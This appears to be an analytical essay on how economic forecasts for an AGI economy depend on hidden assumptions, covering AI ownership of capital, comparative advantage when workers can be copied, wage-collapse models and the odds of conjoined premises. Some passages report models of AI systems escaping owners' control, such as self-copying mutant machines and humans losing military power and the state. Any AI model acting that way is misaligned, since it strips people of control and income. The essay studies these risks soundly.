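One of Kulveit's commenters asked which published conclusions actually fail, and the implicit premises that Mowshowitz identifies raise the same question. As the commenter thought, forecasts of explosive growth and a shrinking labour share seem to hold even if AI systems become consumers.

Economists assume that only humans consume because this defines the purpose of production. Firms pursue profits, but the profits go to people, who spend them on things they want. If AI systems owned capital and spent the income on projects of their own, some production would no longer serve any person. Growth, however, depends on how much the owners reinvest, whether or not they are people. Suppose machines produce output worth 30 percent of their own value each year and lose 5 percent of that value to wear. The economy grows by 15 percent a year if the owners reinvest two-thirds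 of the output, and by 20 percent if they reinvest five-sixths.

The labour share also falls regardless of who receives the rest of the income. If anything, the fall is more certain when AI systems own the capital. Trammell and Patel consider the objection that some jobs, such as performing in a concert, are intrinsically human. People who are rich enough might spend much of their income on concerts and so keep wages up, but an AI system that owned the capital would probably spend little on them.

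Trammell and Patel's forecast of who ends up rich fails if AI systems can own capital. They conclude that wealth will go to those who start rich, save most and invest with the right amount of risk, and the same reasoning would favour AI systems. Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all capital and reinvest five-sixths of its output, while humans reinvest two-thirds. They would own half of all capital after about 108 years, without breaking a law or taking anything from anybody. Mowshowitz finds it funny that the essay treats charitable trusts as a growing class of owner but not AIs. Kulveit adds that AI systems could gain ownership faster, because rapid technical change keeps creating new kinds of capital and they would know better than human investors which kinds to buy. Trammell and Patel assume instead that anyone with a given budget can eventually get equally good AI advice.

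Property rights are a similar assumption. Models need them so that whoever pays for a machine receives its income, and Trammell and Patel need them to last for generations. If somebody stronger can take the machines, the forecast of who inherits them fails, even though the machines keep producing. Growth might slow if owners expected to lose their capital and invested less, but it might speed up if the new owner reinvested everything. Whether property rights stay in force depends mostly on political power. Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel's essay itself recommends taxing large fortunes heavily, which he regards as the nice version of not respecting property.

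Who counts as a consumer affects one growth result, but only by changing what GDP includes. When a firm pays for the electricity that its AI uses, statisticians treat the electricity as a cost of production and leave it out of GDP. If the law made the AI a consumer, the same electricity would become final consumption and GDP would jump. Byrnes makes the same point about slavery. A slave's food was a farm expense, like fuel for a tractor. If the slave became a wage earner who bought the same food, GDP would rise although nobody ate any better.

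### What prices and choices reveal

The assumption that preferences are stable matters little in a growth forecast but a lot in judging whether growth is good for anybody. Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, then rely on two theorems about competitive markets. Under the first welfare theorem, a competitive market leaves no way to make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Under the second, a society can reach any such efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Economists can therefore often treat fairness as a matter for taxes and leave the rest to markets, as Trammell and Patel's proposal largely does.

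In *Post-AGI Economies*, Elija Perrier (2026) gives seven conditions under which the second welfare theorem would still hold in an economy with AI agents. They include that nobody covertly manipulates anybody's preferences, that the set of AI systems whose welfare counts stays fixed, and that institutions can check what the agents actually do. Manipulation is a problem because it makes welfare ambiguous. For example, someone might prefer a free evening to a new phone until a persuasive AI companion changes their mind. When they buy the phone, the market satisfies their preference, but whether they are better off depends on whether we use their old preference or their new one, and prices can't settle that. Perrier sensibly doesn't count ordinary learning and public information as manipulation, since otherwise any advertisement or textbook that changed someone's preferences would violate the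 condition.

Perrier also considers AI agents whose choices vary with the setting in ways that no single ranking of outcomes can explain. Counting such an agent's welfare would require a rule for deciding which of its preferences to use. Perrier calls the idea that AI agents will behave this way a hypothesis. The paper identifies the conditions the theorem needs but doesn't show that real AI systems will break them.

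AI agents can distort prices even if they have no preferences of their own. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider agents that shop on people's behalf and sometimes misjudge what they want. If each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, prices still reflect what people want. If many shoppers use the same AI and it favours a certain marketplace, the mistakes add up and prices reflect people's wishes less accurately. Consumers don't always lose, because mistakes in AI shopping can push a seller's prices down by enough to outweigh the harm from the mistakes.

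*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines can make goods for people or make more machines. Some mutant machines tend to copy themselves faster than the others. If people can't perfectly tell the mutants from the rest, the price system directs resources to the mutants as well, and they spread. In every stable equilibrium, AI produces more AI and human consumption falls to zero. Hadfield and Koh describe this outcome as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem.

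A standard result fails when Ely and Szentes drop the assumption that machines only do what their owners want. Growth forecasts might still hold, because GDP counts investment in machines as well as consumption, but it would be wrong to take that growth as good news for people. Their result also depends on assumptions. In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post about an early draft, the economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the model and suggested relaxing two of them. If costs rise with scale, it will be harder for machines that only copy themselves to keep growing. People might also have better options than destroying a mutant machine, which seemed to be their only option in the draft.

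### Counting agents, firms and competitors

A model of a market requires a count of its participants, but that number may be unclear for AI systems, which can copy themselves, split and merge. This affects wage predictions, because the argument that people always keep some comparative advantage assumes that a busy worker can't make another copy of itself. It also affects measures of inequality. If a million copies of one AI system jointly own a fund, a Gini coefficient could be calculated with one owner or a million, and the results would be very different. The growth calculation above is unaffected, because it depends on total capital and not on the number of owners.

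Hadfield and Koh suggest that firms using copies of the same AI would also make the same mistakes at the same time. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in fifteen minutes. Forecasters who treat a thousand AI-run firms as independent decision-makers will underestimate this risk, though their forecast of average growth may still be accurate.

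Economists explain the size of firms by the cost of coordinating people. A firm grows until buying something from outside is cheaper than organising it inside. Managers can pass on only so much of what they know, and employees may shirk. Hadfield and Koh argue that these are human limits, and that AI agents could share information almost instantly. They describe a model, built by Koh and two colleagues, in which the economy suddenly switches from many specialised firms to a few that operate in many industries as AI makes it cheaper to run different businesses together. But AI agents also make it cheaper to find suppliers and write contracts, which favours small firms, and nobody can say yet which effect is stronger.

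Forecasts of total output usually leave firms out, apparently without harm, but the omission matters more for Trammell and Patel's argument about inequality. They think the rich earn higher returns partly because young private companies grow quickly by taking business from established ones before the public can buy shares. The gap in returns would shrink if large listed companies did the young companies' work themselves, since anyone with an index fund would share in the gains, and it would widen if the large companies were private. How fast inequality rises therefore depends on how firms are organised, and the essay's extrapolation of the trend in private ownership gives only one possible answer.

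More results depend on competition than on any other assumption about markets. Hulten's theorem, which Acemoglu used, requires it, as does the usual assumption that workers and machines earn what they add to output. AI could weaken competition. In experiments, pricing algorithms running independently have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Firms whose AI improves with use might also gain a permanent lead over their rivals. AI shoppers, however, help competition because they can compare every price.

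With less competition, output would be lower and more income would go to the owners of dominant firms. That would strengthen Trammell and Patel's forecast of inequality but change who benefits from it, because owning a share of a dominant firm would matter more than patience.

### Redrawing the line between capital and labour

Nearly every model described so far distinguishes capital from labour. Owners can buy and accumulate capital, while the number of workers is more or less fixed and nobody owns them. Byrnes argues that students of economics also learn to think of capital as something like an injection-moulding machine, which does nothing until somebody uses it. AGI would run companies, learn new skills and find new things to do, which makes it more like labour, except that a factory can make it.

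Byrnes thinks the market for AGI could not settle into an equilibrium. When a country's population grows, wages don't fall steadily, because more people also find more work worth doing. When firms make more of a product, its cost falls with experience. He argues that AGI would have both properties, so making more of it would keep its value up and push its cost down, and firms would make still more. His precedent is the growth of the human population from a few thousand to 8 billion. A commenter objected that a market can clear at every moment and still grow, which economists already understand, and that chips and electricity might run short. Byrnes agreed that this feedback loop couldn't go on without limit, but thought AI would find ways around particular shortages, noting that the brain computes with sugar, water and oxygen. The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because what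 he describes is close to Trammell and Patel's self-replicating factories.

Byrnes's two other complaints are that economists treat GDP as a measure of how much the world changes, and that courses on the gains from trade make people forget that the strong sometimes gain more by taking than by trading. The second complaint fairly describes what Trammell and Patel leave out. It is less clear that economic training is the cause, because Byrnes relies on conversations and on posts by prominent economists, and doesn't compare economists with similar people who never studied economics. One commenter thought economists simply expect less capable AI. Another, an economist, thought Byrnes was right about the profession.

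Others have tried to rebuild the model instead. Jakub Growiec, Julia Jabłońska and Aleksandra Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from physics. Producing anything takes physical action and instructions. They call whatever performs the action hardware, which includes muscles and machines, and whatever supplies the instructions software, which includes human thinking and computer programs. Hardware and software are gross complements, because neither is of use without the other. Within each, people and machines can replace one another:

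output = F(physical labour + physical capital, human thinking + digital software)

The ordinary model of capital and labour is a special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. This simplification was harmless for the industrial economy, but it is a poor one for an economy with AI.

Growiec and colleagues then fitted a version of the model to American data for 1968 to 2019. Human thinking accounted for 42 percent of growth, digital software for 28 percent, physical capital for 24 percent and physical labour for 6 percent. These shares are not very firm, since software's contribution rose to 47 percent and physical labour's turned slightly negative when they allowed jobs to become less routine over time. They chose the model's parameters to match average growth and the labour share, so the close fit does not test the theory.

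In that period human thinking and digital software were still gross complements, because many tasks needed some of each. The forecast depends on whether this changes. If some essential thinking always needs a person, people remain the bottleneck and growth stays near 2 or 3 percent a year, or slows down. If machines can do all of it, software grows with the number of computers and with every improvement in technology, so it soon outpaces hardware. Output can then grow only as fast as hardware, the scarce input. If computing power grows at 20 to 30 percent a year, output would grow about ten times faster than today.

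Growiec and colleagues state most of their simplifications. They assume that energy, raw materials and data never run short, that no law stops software from spreading, and, in the main scenario, that machines can do all essential thinking. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a shorter summary, Growiec adds that the labour share would fall towards zero unless misaligned AI causes a catastrophe first.

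The older models already forecast accelerating growth and a collapsing labour share under full automation. Growiec and colleagues dropped one of the assumptions that Kulveit objects to and got the same result, which supports the commenter. Their hardware-software model does change what economists can infer from history, however. When machines took over physical work, displaced workers moved into jobs that required thinking, and people often cite this as evidence that new jobs always appear. Under the new model, it is evidence only about what happens when thinking remains a human job.

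### Leigh's eight assumptions

Andrew Leigh, the Australian minister, made a different selection in his Australian Treasury lecture of March 2026. He argued that AI makes it harder to read the signals that economists depend on, such as credentials, prices and choices, and he covered eight fields:

| Field | What economists usually assume | How AI may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology raises productivity across the board | It speeds up some tasks, and the hardest remaining ones set the limit |
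| Wages | Technology favours educated workers because their skills are scarce | Routine thinking becomes cheap |
| Education | Someone who can do a task has learned it | Students can produce good work without learning |
| Contracts | Incentives keep agents from shirking | Software doesn't shirk, but people struggle to specify what they want |
| Expertise | Information is scarce | Advice is plentiful, and somebody willing to take responsibility is scarce |
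| Welfare | Choices reveal preferences | AI helps to form the preferences |
| Innovation | Good ideas are scarce | Choosing among many ideas becomes the hard part |
| Trade | Countries export what their resources and skills favour | Countries can buy skill as software |

His point about production shows how a familiar conclusion can reverse. He describes work by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a product's quality is the quality of each task multiplied together. If a worker splits a day between two tasks and reaches a quality of 0.5 on each, the product has a quality of 0.25. If a machine takes over one task and also reaches 0.5, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and reach 1, which doubles the product's quality to 0.5. In this setting, automating part of a job can raise the worker's pay, because the remaining task becomes more valuable.

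The evidence on trade is weaker. Leigh notes that India accounts for 16.5 percent of visits to ChatGPT and only 3 to 4 percent of world GDP, and infers that AI is spreading expertise more evenly than income. But India also has more than a sixth of the world's people, so the figure mostly shows that Indians use ChatGPT about as much as people elsewhere, not that they use it to compete for skilled work.

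Only two of Leigh's fields overlap much with Kulveit's list. Leigh discusses preferences directly, and his discussion of contracts covers the boundaries of firms. He consistently treats AI agents as acting for people, and he doesn't ask whether they might own capital or who would enforce property rights if they did. That is reasonable in a lecture about research questions raised by the AI of early 2026, and his list is probably more useful than Kulveit's for forecasting wages over the next few years. But it helps little with Trammell and Patel's forecast, which depends on who owns the machines a century from now.

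## Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Several writers expect people to keep well-paid work however good AI becomes, and they usually cite comparative advantage, a principle economists developed to explain international trade. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) made a widely discussed version of the argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may one day do every task better than any person, but still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have good jobs. The principle is a local model simple enough to test with arithmetic.

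### Two workers and two goods

Suppose Ada can bake 100 loaves or sew 50 shirts in a day, and Ben can bake 40 loaves or sew 5 shirts. Ada is better at both, but she gives up only 2 loaves for each shirt she sews, while Ben gives up 8. If Ben sews one fewer shirt and Ada sews one more, he bakes 8 more loaves and she bakes 2 fewer, so they have the same number of shirts and 6 extra loaves to share. Economists call what a worker gives up the opportunity cost. Ben has a comparative advantage in baking because his opportunity cost is lower. He gives up fewer shirts per loaf than Ada does, even though she bakes faster.

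If a loaf sells for $4 and a shirt for $16, Ben earns $160 a day by baking and would earn $80 by sewing. Ada earns $800 a day by sewing, so a bakery would have to pay her $800 to bake 100 loaves a day, or $8 a loaf. Ben's job is safe only because there is just one Ada and she is busy sewing.

### Copying the better worker

Now suppose Ada is an AI system and anyone can run another copy of her for $50 a day. A copy bakes a loaf for 50 cents and sews a shirt for $1, and competition pushes prices down to those costs. Ben's 40 loaves now sell for $20. The general rule is

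Ben's wage ≤ cost of running a copy × (Ben's output ÷ the copy's output)

which here gives $50 × 40/100 = $20. No employer would pay more, since running a copy would be cheaper. If a copy cost $5 a day, Ben could earn at most $2.

Comparative advantage still holds. Ben still gives up 8 loaves to make a shirt, while a copy gives up 2, so he should still bake, and he still gains from trade. But the principle doesn't determine how much he earns. Barnett (2025) raises this objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, noting that the principle is compatible with wages too low to buy food.

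At the new prices, Ben's $20 buys 40 loaves, as his old wage did, and 20 shirts instead of 10. So far he has lost nothing, because he can always eat what he bakes. But he is worse off if he needs things that the copies don't make cheaper. If his rent is $60 a day, he could pay it before and can't now. He could also lose the use of his oven if its owner would rather sell it and buy computers.

Trammell distinguishes these cases in a 2025 post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, and doubling both workers and machines doubles output, wages stop growing but don't fall. Wages fall if people and machines have to share a fixed stock of natural resources, or if owners move their capital from tools that help workers to machines that need no workers.

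Barnett's forecast depends mainly on resources whose supply is fixed, such as land. If land receives 10 percent of income, and AI multiplies both workers and machines a thousandfold on the same land, the wage halves. Doubling productivity through better technology would offset this, so Barnett thinks wages could hold steady or rise for many years, until innovation slows. He guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and 2 in 3 within 100. People could still live well on dividends or government payments.

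### When computing power is scarce

Smith argues that comparative advantage still applies when AI workers can be copied, because each copy needs computing power and the world has only so much of it at any moment. In his example, one unit of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor provides an appointment worth $200. The AI's appointment is worth five times as much as the doctor's, but its owner earns more by using it for engineering, so the human doctor still treats patients.

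In this case, her pay can't exceed what the computing power needed to replace her would earn in its best other use. An AI would need a fifth of a unit to do her work, and that fifth would earn $400 in engineering. She earns only $200 because that is what her appointment is worth. Suppose companies then build more chips and run out of valuable engineering projects, so that a unit's best other use is worth only $500. A fifth of a unit now costs $100, so she can't charge more than that. Her pay starts to fall once a unit's best other use is worth less than $1,000.

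Smith thinks demand for AI will prevent this, because the opportunity cost of using AI rises without limit as AI makes society richer. Some recent evidence supports him. In a June 2026 interview, Patel noted that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, although the world has far more computing power. Trammell, one of his guests, said that over the longer run, under Moore's law, the value of a computation halves every 18 months because people keep running out of valuable uses. Three years of high rents are not enough to show which pattern will last.

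Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models this scarcity formally. In the model, either people or computers can do each kind of work, and computers need a certain amount of computing power to match a person at it. Restrepo assumes that AGI makes this amount finite for all work, and that total computing power is limited at every moment but grows without bound. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which can stay fixed while the economy grows.

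In the long run, computers do all the bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might seem to imply that AI systems would make bread and leave wine to people. Restrepo uses that example in his slides to show why the division can't last. As computing power grows, bread becomes plentiful while the supply of wine stays the same. An extra bottle of wine becomes worth far more than extra bread, so it becomes worthwhile to use computers for wine too. This is consistent with David Ricardo's original theory of trade, which requires only one of two countries to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their prices, just as Ada's copies both bake and sew.

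If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes a simple sum:

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

A is the output from one more unit of computing power, and a worker earns A times the computing power needed to replace them. The labour share is total wages divided by total output, so it tends to zero as computing power grows. Supplementary work may stay human, but it pays less than A times the computing power needed to automate it, since otherwise firms would automate it.

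The limit may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ for all 8 billion people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply, puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² in 2025. That capacity would have to double 13 to 20 times to match humanity's, and the labour share would still be half at that point. Better algorithms could make that happen sooner.

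The reply argues that people could keep a positive share for much longer, because physical tasks that feel effortless to us take machines enormous amounts of computing. It presents this as dropping an assumption that all tasks take the same amount of computing to automate, but in Restrepo's model the amount already differs between tasks. People keep their share indefinitely only if some essential task is impossible to automate or computing power stops growing, and either would contradict one of his two assumptions.

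Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If they did, workers could earn more by setting up a zone without AGI and working as before. But the proof assumes that the economy before AGI has no computing power, so the guarantee doesn't protect what workers already gain from using computers.

When Restrepo lets computers do science as well, his equations imply that wages grow again. If computing power grows by 20 percent a year and quadrupling it doubles productivity, output grows by about 30 percent a year and wages by about 10 percent. Wages rise, as in Smith's account, but the labour share still goes to zero.

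### Rising wages, then a collapse

Restrepo mostly describes where the economy ends up, while Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look more closely at the path. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that the threshold for automation rises over time. Machines and people are equally good at tasks below the threshold, and only people can do those above it. The tasks are gross complements. Automation raises wages by letting plentiful machines do more of the work, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also lowers wages by crowding the same number of people into fewer tasks.

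In one of their examples, the economy has ten machines for every worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between tasks. Their formula gives these results, with output and the wage set to 1 when machines do nothing:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
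| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

The wage rises almost sevenfold, then falls by 85 percent as machines become able to do just another 8 percent of tasks. With ten machines per worker, labour stops being scarce once machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, and from then on a worker earns the same as a machine. The final wage equals the wage with no automation, so workers lose everything that machines had added to their pay. This outcome is consistent with Restrepo's guarantee, which shows that the guarantee is weak.

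The table holds the number of machines fixed. In practice automation makes machines more profitable, so owners build more of them, which helps to keep labour scarce. Korinek and Suh treat wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment, and simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise roughly in step with output, by about 2% a year |
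| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do everything by year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do everything by year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, then progress slows | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

If some tasks always remain that only people can do, wages depend on how fast such tasks decline. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow fastest if the remaining human tasks decline by 9 percent a year, and permanently stop growing if they decline by more than 18 percent a year.

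Adding a scarce natural resource to the model makes the outlook for wages worse. If minerals receive a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Automating research has the opposite effect and can restart wage growth after a collapse. Korinek and Suh say that a model with both forces is beyond the scope of their paper, so the paper doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

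Trammell disputes the level at which their wages settle after full automation. He argues that equally reasonable ways of setting up the calculation could put it almost anywhere, and says Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for their choice. So the 85 percent figure is of little use as a forecast. Trammell and Korinek agree more closely on how wages change after full automation, since wages also stagnate in Trammell's version when machines are perfect substitutes for workers and nothing else is scarce.

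### Frictions and the human touch

Wages can be lower than the caps described so far. Suppose it costs an employer $25 a day to supervise Ben and check his loaves. He saves the employer only $20 a day in computing, so nobody will hire him even if he works for nothing. Such costs matter little when a worker produces $160 a day, which may be why people who use the textbook example tend to omit them.

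Patel expects such frictions to grow, because firms will organise production around machines that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell added that one human could spoil the work of many machines. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a product's quality equals the qualities of its tasks multiplied together. If machines do all ten tasks at a quality of 0.99, the product's quality is 0.90. If a person does one of those tasks at 0.8, it falls to 0.73. For a product worth $1,000 at perfect quality, the firm loses about $170 by using that person, before paying any wage.

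Some frictions protect human workers instead. The law may require a licensed human, and buyers may want someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will keep some value as the "verifiers of last resort" for AI's work, but calls the human advantage in handling unknown situations "strictly provisional". Trammell thinks licensing rules are transitional too.

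Work that buyers specifically want a person to do is more likely to provide lasting jobs. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest and judge "nostalgic" and show that enough of them could keep wages growing after machines can do everything. The economist Alex Imas, Patel's other guest, described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one print existed, they bid much more for it if a person had made it. When there were 500, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI-made one didn't change. Buyers seem to have paid for a connection with the artist, which is hard to mass-produce. Imas thinks the same preference could sustain ordinary jobs, such as that of a doctor who leaves the paperwork to machines but still delivers the diagnosis, though he says nobody has the data to tell how many.

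*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) likewise argues that cheap machine output lowers the price of human work less when buyers pay for its human origin. But, like the concerts that Trammell and Patel considered, such work sustains the labour share only if buyers spend much of their income on it. Trammell compares the forecast that they will to one by a medieval Mongolian economist who knew only horses, yoghurt, yurts and singers. The economist might have concluded that rich descendants would tire of horses, yoghurt and yurts and spend everything on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share. Restrepo doubts that such work can raise pay widely, because even if everybody came to treasure some form of art, only a few artists would earn growing wages. These are good reasons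 to expect a small labour share, but they don't rule out decent pay for the people who do this work.

### The condition that decides the answer

When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he complained that most readers had missed his condition. He had claimed only that people might keep good jobs if something limited AI but not them, such as a shortage of computing power. The complaint is partly fair, because the original essay does state the condition. It also discusses the horses that lost their work to motor vehicles. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the land and care they needed became more valuable for other uses. Smith warns that AI could outbid people for energy in the same way, and that governments might have to limit its use.

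Smith promises plentiful, high-paying jobs in his headline, but the condition he relies on, that computing power is limited, is too weak to guarantee them. Computing power is also limited at every moment in Restrepo's model, and wages still hit a cap because the limit keeps rising. The outcome for wages depends on whether computing power grows faster than people find valuable new uses for it. Smith dismisses this concern in an update to the essay, where he says that no amount of abundance could make comparative advantage irrelevant. He is right that comparative advantage would still determine who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays well, and someone who relied on the essay to plan a career could be badly misled.

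Korinek and Suh's model is just as narrow, and leaves out politics and any possibility that AI systems own capital. But they state in their abstract what the outcome depends on. Wages may rise forever if there is always enough work that machines can't yet do, and they collapse if the complexity of human tasks is limited. Smith recommends the paper in another update and describes the difference between its good and bad outcomes as an edge case, with wages falling suddenly when machines take over the last task. But in the table above, wages start to fall while humans still do 17 percent of tasks.

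## Whether ten ignored considerations make a model worthless

Smith's forecast of plentiful, high-paying jobs fails if one condition fails, namely that valuable uses for computing power keep pace with its supply. Most forecasts of an economy with AGI depend on several conditions at once, and Kulveit thinks the risks multiply. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, he asks readers to imagine that the usual view of each crucial consideration has a 60 percent chance of being right and a 40 percent chance of being wrong. An economist who ignores ten of them has in effect bet on the usual view ten times. The analysis then holds in

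0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

of possible worlds, or about one in 165. Kulveit concludes that such results have "basically no practical relevance."

He meant these numbers as an illustration, but his actual estimates are similar. In a reply to a commenter, he put the chance that the central assumptions hold at no more than about 1 in 1,000 for Acemoglu's productivity forecast and 1 in 100 for Trammell's essay. Ten independent assumptions would all hold with those probabilities if each had a 50 percent chance in Acemoglu's case and a 63 percent chance in Trammell's.

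The 0.6 percent figure is right only if all of the following are true:

- The economist has ignored ten considerations, each able to reverse the result.
- Each has a 40 percent chance of going against the usual view.
- They are independent, so learning that one assumption holds tells us nothing about the others.
- A single failure is enough to spoil the analysis.
- The economist claims that the result will come about, and not only that it follows from the assumptions.

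### How many considerations are crucial

The number of crucial considerations a forecast ignores depends on the question. Whether AI systems can own capital isn't crucial to forecasting the capital share, but it is crucial to forecasting who will be rich in a century, as is whether property stays secure. If an economist ignores one crucial consideration in the first forecast and three in the second, Kulveit's odds give 60 percent for the first and 22 percent for the second. Trammell and Patel make both forecasts in the same essay, so no single percentage applies to the whole essay.

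A forecast that almost certainly gets some detail wrong can still be roughly right, because many considerations change only the size of an effect. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will add 10 percent to GDP, and overlooks ten independent factors that each have a 40 percent chance of moving the true figure up or down by a tenth of its value. The chance that none of them matters is only 0.6 percent. But on average four will matter, and they will partly cancel, so the true figure will typically be between 8 and 12 percent. Even if four factors all pushed in the same direction, it would be roughly 7 or 15 percent, and AI would still add to GDP.

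Adding an omitted consideration can also strengthen a conclusion. Korinek and colleagues left out some of the feedback between research and automation, and including it would raise their growth figures.

Kulveit gives no reason for choosing 40 percent, and the result depends heavily on it. If each of ten independent assumptions has an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 11 percent. At 90 percent it is 35 percent, and at 95 percent it is 60 percent. The calculation can also be too generous to a model. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast requires AI to stay roughly as it was in 2023. That has already turned out to be false, which is enough to invalidate the forecast without multiplying any probabilities.

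### Assumptions that hold or fail together

Multiplying 0.6 by itself is correct only if the considerations are independent, and several of Kulveit's aren't. If people keep firm control of AI systems, those systems are less likely to manipulate anyone's preferences or seize property. Suppose people have a 50 percent chance of keeping control. If they do, each of the ten assumptions has a 90 percent chance of holding, and if they don't, 30 percent. Each assumption is still 60 percent likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold rises to 17 percent.

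| How ten assumptions, each 60 percent likely, are related | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.6% |
| They depend partly on whether people control AI, as above | 17% |
| Two independent causes decide five each | 36% |
| One cause decides all ten | 60% |
| They conflict with one another | As low as 0% |

Kulveit worries about the last row. He thinks that in the worst cases an economist's assumptions contradict one another, or at least make one another less likely. His example is economists who treat AI as capital that anyone can buy and copy, and also expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable, although cheap copying undermines it.

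Most models probably fall somewhere in the middle of the table. Control over AI affects many of the assumptions, but not all. For example, firms could merge or split in new ways even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

### When two errors cancel

Kulveit defines a crucial consideration as one that can flip the result. If we take this literally for a yes-or-no question, such as whether wages will rise, then two flips restore the original answer. With two ignored considerations, the model is right if neither goes against it (36 percent) or if both do (16 percent), which makes 52 percent. In general, with n independent considerations,

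chance of a correct answer = ½ × (1 + 0.2ⁿ)

which gives 60 percent for one consideration, 50.4 percent for three, and 50.000005 percent for ten.

This hardly makes the model useful, because a coin flip would do as well. But it does show that 0.6 percent can't be the chance that the conclusion is true. If a model answered yes-or-no questions wrongly 99.4 percent of the time, forecasters could reverse its answers and almost always be right. Kulveit calculated the chance that every assumption holds. When some of them fail, the model is no longer evidence about the conclusion, and we are left with what we would have believed without it.

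### When the claim is only "if A, then B"

An engineer who calculates that a bridge would collapse in a magnitude 8 earthquake has made no mistake if the earthquake never comes. Likewise, an economist who writes "if A, then B" is wrong only if A could happen without B. Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's forecast of unbounded inequality follows from their premises but thinks the premises describe an absurd world, and these views are compatible.

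Extreme inequality could be likely even if Trammell's assumptions are unlikely to hold. Suppose they have a 1 in 100 chance of holding, which is Kulveit's figure, and that extreme inequality is certain if they do. Inequality could also become extreme for other reasons, for example because a few people control the most capable AI systems. If it became extreme in half of the cases where the assumptions fail, the overall chance of extreme inequality would be 50.5 percent.

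Kulveit could fairly answer that someone deciding which taxes to support needs to know how likely A is. Trammell and Patel recommend a tax, and their subtitle is an unconditional forecast. But A can be worth studying even if it is very unlikely, when it would do great damage, as an earthquake would, or when people can choose whether to bring it about.

### Ten caveats or one

The commenter who asked Kulveit for a model whose conclusion fails also questioned how many separate assumptions Trammell had made. Kulveit had linked to an analysis of Trammell's essay by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and fully endorsed six of its points. The commenter thought these six came down to two worries, that AI agents might be misaligned in ways that are bad for people and that the institutions of law, democracy and markets might break down. If so, one short disclaimer would cover them. On Kulveit's odds, the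 chance that every assumption holds is 5 percent with six independent assumptions and 36 percent with two.

Kulveit replied, using his example of the AI-run science foundation, that a debate about distribution has to specify what and whom the AI is aligned to. The commenter agreed that AI agents would be better placed than outsiders to pick the best new businesses, but thought that they could do this for human clients and that an AI would need only "a fairly minimal sort of alignment" to hand over the money it made.

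This is a good answer to the worry that ordinary investors will miss the best investments. It doesn't deal with the foundation, which pays nobody because its founder wanted it that way.

A better caveat would say that the forecast requires people to own the capital and receive its income. That single condition covers rebellious AI, failed courts and obedient foundations. Readers could compare it with ownership records without first agreeing on what "aligned" means. To judge how likely the condition is to hold, they would still need to study politics and technology as well as economics.

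### Long chains of futurist reasoning

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, had already made a similar objection to the other side. Mowshowitz quotes it in his survey of the debate over Trammell and Patel's essay. Krier thinks that discussions of the far future rest on many assumptions, any of which could change the prediction, and that people forget how fragile this makes the predictions. He calls this "some variant of the conjunction fallacy," the mistake of thinking two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. He finds long-range predictions useful for widening the range of options, but rarely good enough to act on decisively now.

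Integrative analysis is open to this objection because every new discipline can add a step to the argument. Mowshowitz relays an argument of Kulveit's in which people's share of capital goes to zero, then their share of useful military capability does too, so their threats no longer work and they lose control of the state. If each of these four steps had an independent 60 percent chance, the whole sequence would have a 13 percent chance. But the steps aren't independent, since people who own almost nothing would find it hard to pay for an army. If the first step has a 60 percent chance and each later step has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the sequence has a 44 percent chance.

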